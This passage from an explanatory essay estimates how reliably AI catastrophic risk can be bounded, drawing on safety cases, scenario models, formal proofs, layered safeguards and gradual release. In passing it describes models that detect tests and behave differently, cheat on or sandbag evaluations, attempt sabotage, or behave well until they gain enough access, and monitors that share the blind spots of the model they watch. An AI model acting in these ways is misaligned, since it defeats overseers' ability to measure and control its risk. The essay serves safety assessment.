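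A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic for ordinary science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can occur in the theory, the model built from it or the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years.

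Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. This is their reply to the objection that extra uncertainty might just as well make the true risk lower. By the same reasoning, almost any correction to an estimate close to 100% will lower it. If Yampolskiy's argument for a 99.99% risk has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 91%.

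A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The overall risk in the 1% example then falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But two arguments about the same AI model often share data and assumptions. If the second is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the overall risk falls only to about one in 200,000.

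### Risk models built from scenarios

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying. Ziosi and colleagues describe recent proposals to adapt such methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. Experts have to estimate many of the probabilities themselves, since there are few accidents to count.

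In an invented example, there is a 20% chance in a given year that a group tries to use an AI model for a biological attack, a 10% chance that it gets past the safeguards, a 10% chance that it then produces a working pathogen, a 20% chance that it releases the pathogen, and a 25% chance that the release causes a large outbreak. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

Suppose each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, with 90% confidence. If the errors are independent, the yearly risk could be from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 860. The average over this range is about 1 in 3,300, three times the central figure, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could not tell from this model whether the company met it. If the experts are all too optimistic by a factor of three, the true risk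 is 243 times the central estimate.

The model also covers only the routes to disaster that somebody thought of, so a complete total would be higher. Koessler and colleagues would rather base most decisions on capability thresholds because of such uncertainty.

Scenario models are more useful for comparing safety measures than for measuring risk. If better safeguards halve the chance that someone gets past them, the risk from this route halves, whatever the other four numbers are. A company can therefore use such a model to decide which safety measures to spend money on, but not to determine whether its product is safe enough.

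### What a safety case adds

A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI researchers had borrowed the name while leaving out much of the method.

Aviation engineers build a system's safety case throughout its life. They consider an engine safe because of decisions made from the first design onwards, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues warn that such documents can become "paper safety", used to approve a decision without improving it.

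They want safety cases to include earlier choices, such as whether developers changed the training to limit what the model learns about dangerous biology, or chose a design whose reasoning people can no longer read. This would make the case stronger, because evidence about how a model was built doesn't depend on how it behaves when it detects signs of a test. OpenAI has since introduced reviews before staff use a model and before its release, which address part of the criticism.

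Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that asking developers to argue for safety harms their reasoning, and that they should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case do collect evidence of risk throughout development. That is a fair defence of the method, but a company that wants to release a product still has a reason to collect the favourable evidence first.

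A longer safety case isn't necessarily more reliable. If an argument depends on 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. A company's past success is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Under a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). That gives 92% after ten safe releases, and it applies only if the next model is similar to the last ten.

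### What a proof can guarantee

No program can check every other program for safety, but engineers can prove that some programs have specific properties. Littlewood and Strigini see two limits to such proofs. People and proof-checking software can make mistakes, although better techniques should make these rare. The harder problem is that a proof relies on a mathematical model, which can differ from the real world.

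For AI, the most promising use of formal proof is to check a small program that limits what the model can do. Suppose an AI agent can pay suppliers only through a program that refuses any payment that is above £1,000 or would take the day's total above £10,000. Engineers could prove that the program enforces both limits. The company would then know the most it could lose in a day without having to understand the agent. But nobody can write a similar limit for an agent's advice, because there is no formal definition of advice that leads to disaster.

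Practical experience with proofs is also less informative than it should be. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that the tools had improved greatly since their first paper, but that nobody was recording how often properties engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### Layers of protection and gradual release

British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. If a plant needed more protection than that, engineers had to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI company that can't fully trust a well-behaved model can similarly add filters, monitors, restricted access and a way to shut the system down.

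If three safeguards each miss 1 attack in 100, and they fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 is of a kind that defeats all three, the combined rate is about a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. AI monitors trained on similar data to the model they watch could easily share its blind spots.

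When failures are very rare, testing cannot rule out that programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

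Gradual release provides evidence from real use. A company could start with a small group of customers, watch for problems, and expand only if there are none. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage with k times as many uses could bring up to 3k failures, or 30 for a tenfold expansion. That may be tolerable if a failure means a wrong refund, especially if the company stops at the first one. Gradual release doesn't help with a failure that nobody can reverse, or with a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage.

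Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could face less strict requirements when they first enter service. They added that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should disguise it by overstating the technical evidence. Early users who know that an AI system's safety is unproven can agree to take that risk, but bystanders have no such choice.

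### Which levels of risk are within reach?

There is no fixed limit to what evidence can show. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who thought they had proposed one. They point out that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, though the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the automatic checking of the results are correct. For AI, the limit depends mostly on whether testers can observe the failure directly.

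The table gives rough judgements for claims about a single AI system. The last three rows assume that if the safety argument is flawed, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 10%.

| Claim | What it would take | Within reach now? |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 clean, realistic trials | Yes |
| It leaks customers' data in fewer than 1 in a million requests | 3 million clean, realistic trials | Yes, if the automatic checks are reliable |
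| It attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 clean trials that it can't tell from real work | Only in part |
| The yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1% | A chance below 10% that the argument is flawed | Possibly |
| The yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 | A chance below 1 in 1,000 that the argument is flawed | No |
| The yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in a million | A chance below 1 in 100,000 that the argument is flawed | No |

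The assumed 10% is far too high for a weak system. A chatbot that can only answer questions about train times is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if every argument about its good behaviour is wrong. If that risk is one in a million, the developer can support a very low risk estimate with a mediocre argument.

Developers of more capable systems have relied on a similar argument, that a model cannot do enough damage to matter. Its advantage is that testers can measure ability more easily than intentions, though a model may cheat on tests or do worse than it could. But the argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI could no longer use it for cyberattacks once GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical threshold. The company then had to show that its safeguards would hold and that the model would not misuse its abilities. Good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of the latter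 if the model can tell it is being tested.

Even the assumption of 10% might be too low for a superintelligent system. Nobody has yet been able to study such a system, but to show that it met Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for risks to the public, its developer would need an argument more reliable than the average published scientific paper.
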